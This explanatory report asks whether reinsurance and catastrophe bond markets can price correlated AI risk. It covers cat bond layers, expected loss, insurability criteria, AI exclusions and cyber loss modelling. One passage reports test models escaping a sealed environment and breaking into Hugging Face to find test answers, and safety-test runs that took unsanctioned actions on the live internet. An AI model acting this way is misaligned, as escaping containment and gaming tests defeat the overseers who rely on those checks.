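# Can reinsurance and catastrophe bond markets price correlated risk from transformative AI?

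## How catastrophe risk is insured and sold to investors

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to cover part of their own losses. Catastrophe bonds pass similar risks to investors, who lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs. Both markets price rare, very large losses from events such as hurricanes and earthquakes, including a few with little history, such as pandemics and cyber attacks. They are therefore an obvious place to look for a price on a large failure of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody can estimate the cost of such a failure from past claims, and reinsurers face a milder form of this problem every year.

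### Pooling, and where it stops working

Ordinary insurance relies on pooling. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses worth $200,000 each, and each house has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. The insurer should expect about 100 fires and $20 million of claims a year. If the fires start independently, there will be between 80 and 120 of them in about 19 years out of 20, so a premium somewhat above $2,000 per house and a modest reserve will nearly always cover the claims.

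If the same houses were all on one stretch of coast and faced, instead of fires, a hurricane with a 1% yearly chance of destroying them all, the average yearly loss would still be $20 million. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other one. Selling more policies on that coast would only increase the loss in that year.

The 1994 Northridge earthquake cost California's insurers $12.5 billion, more than all the earthquake premiums they had collected in the state over the previous 80 years, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). Two years earlier, Hurricane Andrew had caused $15.5 billion of insured losses and bankrupted eight insurers.

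Insurers usually pass part of their catastrophe risk to reinsurers, which can spread it more widely than a local company can by covering Florida wind, Japanese earthquakes and European storms together. The biggest reinsurers, Swiss Re and Munich Re, each took in about $43 billion of premium in 2025. *Beyond the Basics* (2026), a set of training slides from the Griffith Insurance Education Foundation, explains that reinsurers cover either a proportion of every loss or only the extreme end of losses. The slides list weather, road conditions and changes in legal standards as three reasons why losses on many policies might move together. A change in legal standards can raise the cost of liability claims everywhere at once, which matters for AI because courts have yet to settle many questions about who is liable for what.

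### Layers

Reinsurance contracts that cover the extreme end do it in slices. A layer is the slice of loss a contract covers. It runs from its attachment point, the size of loss at which the contract starts to pay, up to its exhaustion point, where the contract has paid all it can. If the total loss is L, the attachment point A and the exhaustion point E, the contract pays

min( max(L − A, 0), E − A ).

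An insurer might keep the first $100 million of hurricane losses itself, pass the next $400 million to reinsurers, and cover losses between $500 million and $600 million with a catastrophe bond. If a hurricane causes $540 million in losses, the insurer pays $100 million, the reinsurers pay $400 million, and the bond's investors lose $40 million. If it causes $700 million, the investors lose their full $100 million, and the insurer also pays the last $100 million unless it bought more cover above $600 million.

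L can be the loss from a single event or the sum of all losses in a year. The catastrophe bond market was split almost evenly between these two forms in 2021, according to *Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021). Some bonds pay out a fixed amount, usually the whole principal, as soon as losses reach the attachment point, instead of using the sliding scale.

Catastrophe bonds usually cover the highest layers because of the cost of capital. A reinsurer can normally back many dollars of coverage with one dollar of capital, because the claims won't all come due at once. That advantage nearly disappears for the most extreme layers. Braun and Kousky say that reinsurers there have to hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of exposure, and their shareholders often want a higher return on it than bond investors do.

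### A catastrophe bond from start to finish

Hurricane Andrew left too little reinsurance for the American coast, so the industry sought capital elsewhere. *A Celebration of 25 years of Insurance-Linked Securitisation through 25 Landmark Deals* (Punter, 2022) recounts the $68.5 million George Town Re transaction, which closed on December 23, 1996, and which people in the market generally regard as the first catastrophe bond. The structure of these bonds has since stabilized. A later bond, Mariah Re, shows all of its parts, including the total loss of investors' money, and the Chicago Fed describes that deal in detail.

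In 2010 the insurer American Family Mutual wanted cover against severe thunderstorms and tornadoes across the United States. It was the sponsor, the company that buys protection through the bond. The deal ran through Mariah Re Ltd, a special purpose vehicle, which is a separate company that exists only for one transaction. The legal separation protects each side from the other's bankruptcy.

Investors paid Mariah Re $100 million for the bonds. Mariah Re put the cash in a money market fund holding US Treasury debt, where it served as collateral, so the money was already set aside if American Family ever had a valid claim. American Family paid Mariah Re $6.25 million a year, which Mariah Re passed on to the investors along with the fund's earnings. The investors therefore received roughly the risk-free rate plus 6.25%. The 6.25% is the spread, the yearly interest a bond pays above the risk-free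 rate, and it is the price of the catastrophe risk.

Every such bond needs a trigger, which is the test in the contract that determines whether it pays and how much. Here the trigger was the modelling firm AIR Worldwide's estimate of covered losses across the whole insurance industry. The layer ran from $825 million to $925 million. If the estimate had stayed below $825 million for three years, the investors would have got their $100 million back.

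A catastrophe bond pays according to the contract's measure of a disaster, and that measure can change after the disaster is over. In April and May 2011, 983 tornadoes touched down in the United States. By the end of October, AIR's loss estimate was $836.6 million, which meant a loss of $11.6 million for investors in American Family's catastrophe bond. On November 28, AIR reclassified a Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro". Because its method gave metropolitan losses more weight, the estimate rose to $954.6 million, and the remaining $88.4 million of principal also went to American Family.

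The collateral has failed once. Before 2008 the bank Lehman Brothers acted as a counterparty in several deals, and when it collapsed, so did the prices of the bonds that relied on it. Sponsors issued no new catastrophe bonds between September 2008 and January 2009. After that, deals normally held their collateral in Treasury money market funds. This is an improvement because the sponsor no longer needs a bank or a reinsurer to survive the disaster. The sponsor now depends on the US government honouring its debts and the dollar keeping its value, which are safe assumptions for a hurricane.

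The World Bank issues the bond itself, without a special purpose vehicle, and signs a matching insurance agreement with the government that wants cover. Jamaica had $150 million of this cover when Hurricane Melissa hit in October 2025. The World Bank (2025) announced that the storm's path and central pressure met the contract's conditions and that Jamaica was due the full amount. Confirmation came nine days after landfall.

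### Expected loss, spread and multiple

Before anyone can sell a catastrophe bond, a modelling firm has to estimate how likely a disaster is to trigger a payout. Too few of the most extreme disasters have been recorded to estimate their probability by counting past events, so the firm simulates many possible years. The simulations produce an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability of exceeding each size of loss.

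The invented bond from earlier covers losses from $500 million to $600 million. If the curve shows a 2% yearly chance of a loss above $500 million and a 1% chance of one above $600 million, investors have a 2% chance each year of losing something and a 1% chance of losing everything. They care most about the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss to the layer as a percentage of its size.

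To get it, think of the layer as a stack of 100 million separate dollars. The lowest dollar is gone if the total loss passes $500 million, which has a probability of 2%. The highest is gone only if the loss reaches $600 million, at 1%. Each dollar in between has its own probability, which is the height of the exceedance curve at that point. The expected loss is the average of those heights:

expected loss = 1/(E − A) × ∫ P(L > x) dx, taken from A to E.

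If the curve falls in a straight line from 2% to 1%, the average is 1.5%, or $1.5 million a year. Real curves usually lie below that line. A power-law curve through the same two points gives 1.43%, so averaging the two probabilities slightly overstates the result but is good enough for most purposes.

Suppose the bond pays a spread of 6%. The multiple, the spread divided by the expected loss, is then 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4. Investors collect $6 million a year to bear losses that average $1.5 million. They want more than the average partly because the losses arrive all at once and because the 1.5% is only a model's estimate. Over a three-year term, if the years are independent, they have about a 94% chance of losing nothing and a 3% chance of losing everything.

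For comparison, the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports that Jamaica's new bond has a modelled yearly probability of 3.86% for any payout and 1.08% for a full payout. The average of the two, 2.47%, is close to the modelled expected loss of 2.48%, though this is partly luck, since the bond pays at least 30% of principal whenever it pays at all. Under the terms published at the sale (World Bank, 2026), investors receive a benchmark overnight interest rate, plus 0.12% for lending to the World Bank, plus 6.75% for the hurricane risk. The 6.75% is about 2.7 times the expected loss.

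The sale took place six months after the previous bond had lost its entire principal. Investors still wanted more than was on offer, and the bond grew to $200 million, with 25 investors taking part, up from 15 in 2024. A total loss therefore does not necessarily drive investors away, at least when the model had covered that kind of loss.

### How much money stands behind these promises

Reinsurance capital reached a record $800 billion in 2026, according to the broker Aon (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). Most of it belongs to reinsurers and their shareholders. The remaining $144.5 billion is "alternative" capital, which outside investors supply through catastrophe bonds and similar arrangements.

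Catastrophe bonds alone had almost $65.6 billion outstanding at the end of June (Artemis, 2026, *Catastrophe bond market records that were set in Q2 2026*). The total passed $66 billion in November, with more than $20 billion issued during the year (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*).

Strong investor demand has lowered the return on catastrophe risk. The average spread on new bonds was 0.96 percentage points lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while their average expected loss was 0.30 points higher, according to AM Best figures in Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market* (2026). Investors accepted less compensation for more risk, which the rating agency attributes partly to abundant capital. Spreads therefore depend on the supply of capital as well as the probability of loss, so they are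 an imperfect guide to that probability.

These sums are small compared with total institutional capital. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global Pension Assets Study* (2026) estimates that pension funds in 22 large markets held $68.3 trillion at the end of 2025. Reinsurance capital equals a little over 1% of that, and the catastrophe bond market about 0.1%. The Financial Stability Board (2025) found that non-bank financial institutions, a wider group that includes pension funds and investment funds, held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024.

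The main argument for selling catastrophe risk to investors is that they have far more capital than reinsurers. In the National Academies' *Introduction to Natural Catastrophe Reinsurance* (2025), Integral ILS, a firm that invests in reinsurance, says a worst-case hurricane might cost $750 billion. That equalled all reinsurance capital at the time, but only about 1% of institutional capital, which the firm estimated at $80 trillion. Hurricanes are also unrelated to the business cycle, so adding a little hurricane risk makes a pension fund's portfolio steadier. During the 2008 crisis, catastrophe bond prices hardly moved, apart from those tied to Lehman Brothers.

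That argument holds only if the disaster doesn't also reduce the value of investors' other assets. The Chicago Fed identifies a big earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area as an exception among natural disasters, because it could cause losses on catastrophe bonds and shares together. A large AI failure looks more like that earthquake than like most natural disasters, since pension funds own shares in the companies that build AI and in the companies that depend on it. The trillions in investor capital that make hurricane losses look small may therefore be much less available for this risk.

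### Three sizes of AI loss

"AI risk" covers losses that differ in size by many orders of magnitude, and the machinery above copes with them very differently.

The smallest AI losses are everyday claims, such as when a chatbot quotes a customer the wrong price, a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, or a coding agent deletes a client's database. These losses mostly reach one policyholder at a time, so insurers can pool them as they do house fires. It is unclear whether insurers can gather claims data fast enough to set a sensible premium while the systems keep changing.

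Other losses would be correlated and very large but still payable. One flaw in a model that thousands of companies use, or one AI-driven attack on all of them, would produce claims on a great many policies in the same week. S&P Global Ratings estimates in its *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) that reinsurers could probably withstand industry-wide losses of more than $300 billion and still meet the agency's strictest capital standard. This figure is only a rough guide to the upper range, because S&P was considering natural catastrophes and an AI loss would fall on other kinds of policy. The question for losses of this size is whether anyone can estimate their probability and total well enough for reinsurers and bond investors to quote a price, and whether outsiders could learn anything about the risk from that price.

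Ruin is an outcome in which claims cannot be paid, or payment is worth nothing to those who receive it. Losses can exceed all the capital backing the contracts. A contract can also fail with its collateral intact if the sponsor, the courts or the currency no longer exist when the trustee should release it. An investor who expects never to pay out after ruin, or never to care about having paid, has no reason to charge for that risk. It is therefore unclear whether any contract's price can contain information about the probability of ruin.

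## Deciding whether an AI risk can be insured

Before an insurer estimates the cost of a new risk, it has to decide whether to insure it. The standard checklist comes from Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, who set out nine criteria in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. A risk that does poorly on these criteria can still be insured. In *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (2015), Biener, Eling and Wirfs analysed 994 cyber losses, applied the criteria and found significant problems, yet American insurers now collect billions of dollars a year in cyber premiums.

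The checklist gives very different answers for different AI risks. Suppose that a shop's chatbot promises a customer a warranty that the shop doesn't offer. Or suppose that a developer updates a model that thousands of companies use, and the new version makes the same serious mistake for all of them. Or suppose that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, explains what each criterion requires, and a rough scoring of the three cases looks like this:

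| Criterion | What it requires | Chatbot's false promise | Faulty model update | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, at a predictable rate | Met | Mostly met | Doubtful |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can afford the worst case | Met | Fails | Fails |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Met | Unknown | Unknown |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate and pool | Met, as claims build up | Weak | Fails for severe events |
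| Information asymmetry | The buyer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Fails without testing | Weak | Weak |
| Adequate premium | It covers losses and costs, and buyers can afford it | Met | Fails at high limits | No basis for one |
| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be useful | Met | Too low for large buyers | Far too low |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Met | Met | Doubtful, if it encourages recklessness |
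| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is reasonably clear | Mostly met | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### Where each case fails

The Air Canada chatbot case is an everyday claim that insurers can pool. The chatbot's false statement cost the airline C$812, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Losses like this will keep happening because even the best model makes some mistakes, as Michael von Gablenz of Munich Re points out in Araullo's *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (2026).

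Information asymmetry makes AI risk hard to insure. A shop that runs a chatbot knows which model it uses, what instructions it gave the chatbot and whether anyone reads the transcripts. The insurer usually knows none of this. A shop that has bought cover may stop reading the transcripts (moral hazard), and the shops with the worst chatbots have the most reason to buy cover (adverse selection). In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, those that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for insurance. That fits adverse selection, though a careful firm might also decide to buy cover after a bad experience.

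Testing can solve much of this problem. Munich Re sells a policy called aiSure that pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Its experts examine the model first and base the price on the error rate. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that insurers can cheaply stress-test a live AI system, an advantage they lacked with early nuclear power. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance. But AI systems keep changing, and Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, writing for the Geneva Association, says this makes it hard even to choose when to assess one.

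A faulty model update fails Berliner's criterion on maximum possible loss, because every policyholder that depends on the model may claim at once. Berliner's list has no separate criterion for independence between losses, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-part version that includes one. It finds that dependence on a few model providers violates three of the six criteria: losses are not independent, the maximum loss is unbounded, and buyers would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case. Moral hazard is mild, since policyholders have no influence over the developer's updates. Hallucination, a model's tendency to confidently state falsehoods, meets all six criteria.

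Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment when the models reached the open internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test answers. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. According to CSIS, none of that summer's incidents did substantial harm.

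Insurers therefore have a growing record of small escapes but no record of a catastrophic one. Seismologists can estimate the rate of great earthquakes partly from the rate of small ones, because a known rule relates the two. Nobody has found such a rule for AI systems, so catastrophic escapes do not meet the loss frequency criterion. They do not meet the maximum possible loss criterion either, because the worst outcomes would cause losses greater than the whole industry's capital.

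Assessments of "AI risk" as a whole hide differences between the risks it covers. The Geneva Association scored generative AI as a single category and found that maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry stood out as problems. To illustrate the problem with average loss, CSIS lists costs ranging from Air Canada's C$812, through a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. An insurer has little reason to average these losses, because they come from different risks. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, criminals defrauded Arup, and the Anthropic case concerned the copying of books.

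### Insurable up to a limit

Whether a risk is insurable also depends on how much cover the buyer wants. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) explains that an insurer's limits depend on its business policy, its capacity and the probability of ruin it will accept. An insurer that lowers its probability of ruin by choosing its risks better or buying more reinsurance can then take on new risks, including ones with no history.

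Whether an AI risk can be insured depends heavily on the policy limit, which is the most a policy will pay. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies against a faulty model update, and in the worst case they all claim in full. With a limit of $1 million each, the insurer can lose $1 billion, which a large insurer could survive. With a limit of $50 million each, it can lose $50 billion, or one-sixteenth of the world's reinsurance capital. The event and its probability are the same in both cases, but the risk is insurable at the lower limit and probably not at the higher one.

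Insurers can reduce their maximum possible loss by setting low limits on cover, but those limits may be too low for the buyer. A company that could lose $200 million has little use for $1 million of cover, so the risk meets the criterion for maximum possible loss but not the one for acceptable limits. Large AI developers are in this position. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, against claims that run into the billions.

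Insurers can raise limits as they gain experience. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, covered little and had very low limits. In Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk ‘silent AI’ without exposure visibility* (2026), Raphael Troitzsch of Boston Consulting Group recommends that insurers likewise start AI cover with specific perils and defined limits, then widen it as data comes in.

Estimating risk from past losses should work for chatbot errors, which produce data every year. It works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because years without one reveal little about how likely it is. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and about 99% if it is 1 in 1,000. An insurer that has seen ten such years can therefore hardly tell which of the two risks it faces.

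### Silent cover, exclusions and AI policies

Insurers carry much of today's AI risk through silent cover, meaning policies that neither name the risk nor exclude it. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report from AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re also concluded that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. AIUC sells AI policies, and Lockton Re worked on its report with Armilla, which also sells them, so both had a reason to emphasize the unpriced risk.

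Silent cover may also fail to pay. Araullo describes a scenario from the Lockton Re report in which a chatbot makes false warranty promises although nobody has breached the system. Such a loss falls outside the usual triggers of both cyber and liability policies, so even the most insurable of the three cases can go uninsured. A cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may also not cover what a rogue agent does.

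Insurers whose policies did not mention AI are now adding exclusions for it. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. In July it confirmed that it was drafting more for AI agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion, which removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions with state regulators, who had approved over 80% of such requests by April 2026.

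A smaller group of insurers explicitly covers AI risks. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million. AIUC offers up to $50 million to buyers whose systems pass its safety standard, and outside testers check those systems every quarter. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so the addition doesn't cover businesses that only use ChatGPT.

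Leung and colleagues mapped this market as it stood in May 2026. They listed 55 AI threats and 26 insurance items: 14 products that offer AI cover, 6 older types of policy and 6 exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public evidence. They found affirmative cover in 243, silent cover in 127 and exclusions in 91. The other 969 were irrelevant or had too little public evidence to code. Affirmative cover made up 52.7% of the 461 combinations the coders could classify.

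That percentage probably overstates the cover that exists, and the researchers call it an upper bound. They coded public statements, not contract wording, so a claim on a web page that a policy covers hallucination was enough to count as cover. The count also isn't weighted by how widely insurers use each form. Verisk's exclusion accounts for only 3 excluded combinations and W. R. Berkley's for 39, although any American insurer that uses Verisk's forms can adopt Verisk's exclusion.

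Cover doesn't follow the record of harm very closely either. A companion paper matched the 55 threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, had seven affirmative entries but no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three entries. Drift rarely makes the news, so it may be missing from incident records. For reinsurers, the most important finding is that no product in the study publicly offers to cover the combined losses that one model's failure would cause across many policies.

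### Prudence or retreat

One reason to exclude AI risks is to protect an insurer's solvency. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk doesn't know what to charge or how much capital to hold, and a huge AI loss would leave it less able to pay other customers' claims for fires and accidents. The cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI also rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, which gives insurers another reason for concern. An exclusion also makes the gap in coverage clear, so buyers can look for a policy that fills it. Cyber insurance developed this way, with exclusions first and a separate product later. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI insurance to do the same, and they think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

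CSIS agrees that insurers are acting rationally but objects to the result. Insurers that price a risk can charge careless companies more and require safeguards. If they exclude the risk, no one prices it, and other contracts determine who bears the loss. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, apart from some intellectual property claims. Specialised policies could restore a price, but their coverage limits are low, and cyber insurance, a comparable market, took about 20 years to mature. CSIS fears that many businesses will decide they cannot use AI that they cannot insure.

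That last fear has the weakest support. CSIS compares AI with oil tankers, which most major oil ports turn away if they lack insurance. Some customers do demand proof of insurance from their suppliers, but few businesses face a requirement as strict as the ports'. CSIS also cites a table from the broker Aon that classes 90 of 112 combinations of AI peril and corporate policy as excluded. The table dates from 2023, before the current exclusions, and many of its gaps have nothing to do with AI. For example, an employment policy wouldn't normally cover patent infringement. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, funded the research, which includes licensing such auditors among its recommendations. The point about lost prices has better support, because an insurer that excludes a risk no longer has to price it.

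Trout worries more about silent cover, because insurers that overlook a risk may abandon it all at once. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, they quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover. If Trout is right, excluding a risk before a disaster does less damage than excluding it afterwards.

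Trout also disputes that missing data makes pricing hopeless. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude, while a government report put the rate at one per 20,000. Those insurers covered few plants and could inspect them, so nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent for insuring a few AI developers than for insuring the thousands of businesses that use their models.

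### What an exclusion reveals

It is tempting to read an exclusion as an insurer's judgement that a risk is large. Strictly, it suggests only that the lowest premium the insurer would accept is more than it expects buyers to pay. For a policy that either pays its full limit or nothing, that premium is roughly

lowest premium = p × L + r × K + c,

where p is the yearly probability of a claim, L is the policy limit, K is the capital the insurer must hold for the policy, r is the yearly return its shareholders want on that capital, and c is the cost of examining the buyer and running the policy.

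Suppose each of the 1,000 companies now has a policy with a $10 million limit. Since they might all claim together, the insurer needs $10 million of capital behind every policy. If shareholders want 8% a year on that capital and we leave out c, an insurer that puts the yearly chance of the event at 1 in 10,000 needs a premium of $801,000, and one that puts it at 1 in 100 needs $900,000. If buyers will pay no more than $500,000, both insurers exclude the risk, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Real insurers can use some of the same capital to back unrelated risks, which lowers both premiums, but we can still infer little about p from an exclusion when the cost of capital makes up most of the premium.

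Exclusions are even harder to interpret because insurers have other motives for them. AIG filed for an AI exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it, so the filing only gave it the option. Most insurers that filed used Verisk's templates, so 60 filings are not 60 independent estimates. An insurer may also withdraw because it cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones, even if it thinks the average risk is modest.

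The price of an insurance policy suggests how much the insurer expects to pay in claims. An insurer that charges $200,000 a year for a policy with a $10 million limit presumably expects to pay out less than that per year on average, or under 2% of the limit. But the premium reflects only the first $10 million of the buyer's loss, however large the total loss.

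## How modellers estimate cyber and pandemic losses

Exceedance curves come from computer simulations called catastrophe models. Modellers developed the method for hurricanes and earthquakes, where they could use physics and a long historical record. They later applied it to cyber attacks and pandemics, where they had much less of both. The NotPetya malware of 2017, COVID-19 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 have since given some idea of how well the method works for these newer risks.

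### How a hurricane model works

A catastrophe model has four parts. In a storm model, the hazard part is a catalogue of thousands of simulated storms, each with a track, a wind speed at every point along it and an estimated annual frequency. The exposure part lists the insured buildings, with their locations, construction and value. The vulnerability part converts wind speed into damage, as a share of a building's value. The last part applies the contract terms, such as deductibles and limits, to work out what the insurer pays.

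Suppose a simulated storm hits a house worth $300,000, and the vulnerability curve gives 20% damage at the storm's wind speed there, or $60,000. If the policy has a $6,000 deductible, the insurer pays $54,000. Adding up the payments for every insured house gives the insurer's loss from that storm.

The computer then builds years. For each one it draws a number of storms at random, picks them from the catalogue according to their rates, and adds up the losses. After N simulated years, the exceedance curve is simply a count:

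P(L > x) ≈ (number of simulated years with a loss above x) ÷ N.

If losses exceed $500 million in 200 of 10,000 simulated years and $600 million in 100 of them, the curve shows a 2% annual probability of losses above $500 million and a 1% probability of losses above $600 million. The hypothetical bond with the 1.5% expected loss uses these probabilities.

With only 200 such years, random variation makes the 2% uncertain by about 7% of its value. Simulating a million years cuts that to 0.7%, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the catalogue. If the modeller has set the rate of severe storms 30% too low, they will be about 30% too rare in the simulation however many years it covers.

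For hurricanes, the historical record limits how large such mistakes can be. The US government's hurricane database starts in 1851 and includes about 300 landfalls on the American coast. Engineers can also check vulnerability curves against claims from each new storm. When Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992, the modelling firm AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, far more than most of the market expected. The eventual total was $15.5 billion. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, says Andrew exposed the weakness of the simpler, premium-based measures that insurers had used.

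Even hurricane models can miss an important cause of loss. In 2005 they covered mainly wind and coastal surge, and largely left out the possibility that levees would fail. That year Hurricane Katrina broke the levees around New Orleans and flooded about 80% of the city.

### Building a cyber model without a long record

Cyber models have the same four parts, but the hazard catalogue contains invented incidents instead of storms. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) explains that commercial modellers write narrative scenarios, such as a ransomware outbreak or a cloud outage, then vary the details at random and assign probabilities. *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), an early study of the American market by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the cyber-model vendor CyberCube, used 23 scenarios.

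The exposure part has to show which companies depend on the same suppliers. An outage at one cloud provider can stop two shops on different continents from trading, so a map of their buildings is little help. Insurers collect information about shared suppliers through questionnaires and by scanning the parts of a company's systems that are visible from the internet.

In a simplified calculation, an insurer covers 1,000 companies against income lost when their cloud provider fails. Each company would lose $400,000 a day. Each policy excludes the first 12 hours and pays at most $2 million. If 300 of the companies use a provider that goes down for three days, each can claim for two and a half days, or $1 million, and the insurer pays $300 million. If the outage lasts six days, each claim reaches the $2 million limit and the insurer pays $600 million. If 500 of the companies turn out to use that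 provider, the six-day outage costs the insurer $1 billion.

Insurers often don't know which cloud providers their cyber customers use. In 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, asked them for this information. *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback* (Gerken, 2023) reports that they could name a provider for only about a quarter of policies. Some of those answers apparently came from model vendors' assumptions about market share rather than from data on the particular customers. *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in this year's test several insurers still struggled to get enough detail about their customers' technology and supply chains.

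The vulnerability part estimates how long each company would be down and what that would cost. These estimates matter because lost income makes up most of the cost in some of the largest scenarios. In the 2019 study, it made up 92% of the insured cost of a long outage at a major cloud provider, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019).

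Modellers also rerun real incidents with a few facts changed. WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world in May 2017 until a researcher found a way to switch it off, which could have happened days later or never. Pain cites a CyberCube analysis in which alternative versions of WannaCry cost insurers as much as $35 billion on average, a loss that CyberCube expected about once in 1,100 years. In alternative versions of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which spread through a compromised software update, the median loss was close to $20 billion, expected about once in 200 years. Actual insured losses were under $100 million in both cases.

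These counterfactuals are useful because they get more information out of a short history. A near miss shows that a certain kind of attack can work, so it is better evidence than an invented scenario. But modellers still have to judge how likely each alternative to the events of May 2017 was, and they have no way to test that judgement. When the imagined loss is over 300 times the actual one, nearly all of the estimate comes from that judgement.

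Some plausible events are missing from the catalogues. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a white paper by two insurers, a broker and a modelling firm, says that cyber models concentrate on widespread malware and outages of important services. The models don't fully cover attacks that severely damage a few similar companies, like the 2025 series against the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. An insurer that specialises in one industry could lose more from such a series than from a global outage. The group adds that insurers may refuse to believe a model that includes these events, because they have seen so few of them.

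### How far the estimates differ

Guy Carpenter compared the three longest-established cyber models, from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS. Their estimates of the loss that the market should expect once in 50 years ranged from about $5 billion to $25 billion, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high*. For a 1-in-200-year loss, Singh (2024) gives a range of $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion in *Cyber models view of risk not necessarily converging*.

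The gap looks worse when expressed as a probability. The highest estimate of a 1-in-50-year loss is well above the lowest estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss. An investor asked to cover losses above $20 billion could therefore be told that the yearly chance of losing money is more than 2% or less than 0.5%, depending on which model the seller used.

Some of the differences come from what the vendors chose to include. ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* reports that CyberCube's ransomware scenario affected more companies than its rivals' did, and that its data theft scenario included financial fraud. Missing data explains more of the differences. Guy Carpenter's analysis, which Pain reproduces, found that the size of the insured company was the best predictor of disagreement between vendors. Their estimates differed most for companies with under $5 million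 in revenue, because vendors know little about how these companies operate and fill the gaps in different ways.

Even if insurers agreed about what a cyber event would cost, they could disagree tenfold about the average yearly loss because they expect such events at different frequencies. In its 2022 test, the PRA gave insurers the same scenario, a seven-day global outage of everything a cloud provider hosts, and asked how often they expected an industry loss of that kind. The middle half of the answers ranged from once in 50 years to once in 500. The participants' combined loss was £9.2 billion before reinsurance, which averages £184 million a year at the first frequency and £18.4 million at the second.

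The evidence also supports a more optimistic reading. Some early models estimated the 1-in-100-year loss for American cyber insurers at more than 550% of their yearly premiums. Pain reports that by 2024 all three vendors estimated it at below 300%. Guy Carpenter also finds that cyber models agree with each other at least as closely as models of earthquakes or terrorism do.

That comparison cannot detect differences in the overall size of vendors' loss estimates, because it uses the ratio of the average loss in the worst 1-in-200 years to the average loss in all years. If one vendor's estimates were exactly double another's at every point in the distribution, both would have the same ratio, and the comparison would show perfect agreement. Convergence is also weak evidence that the models are right, because no catastrophe has occurred to test them. Pain acknowledges that the vendors may all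 be missing the same thing, in which case the spread between their estimates would understate the uncertainty.

### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost

On June 27, 2017, attackers sent the NotPetya malware through an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The malware used known weaknesses in Windows to spread between computers and destroyed their data. The shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck were among the victims. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

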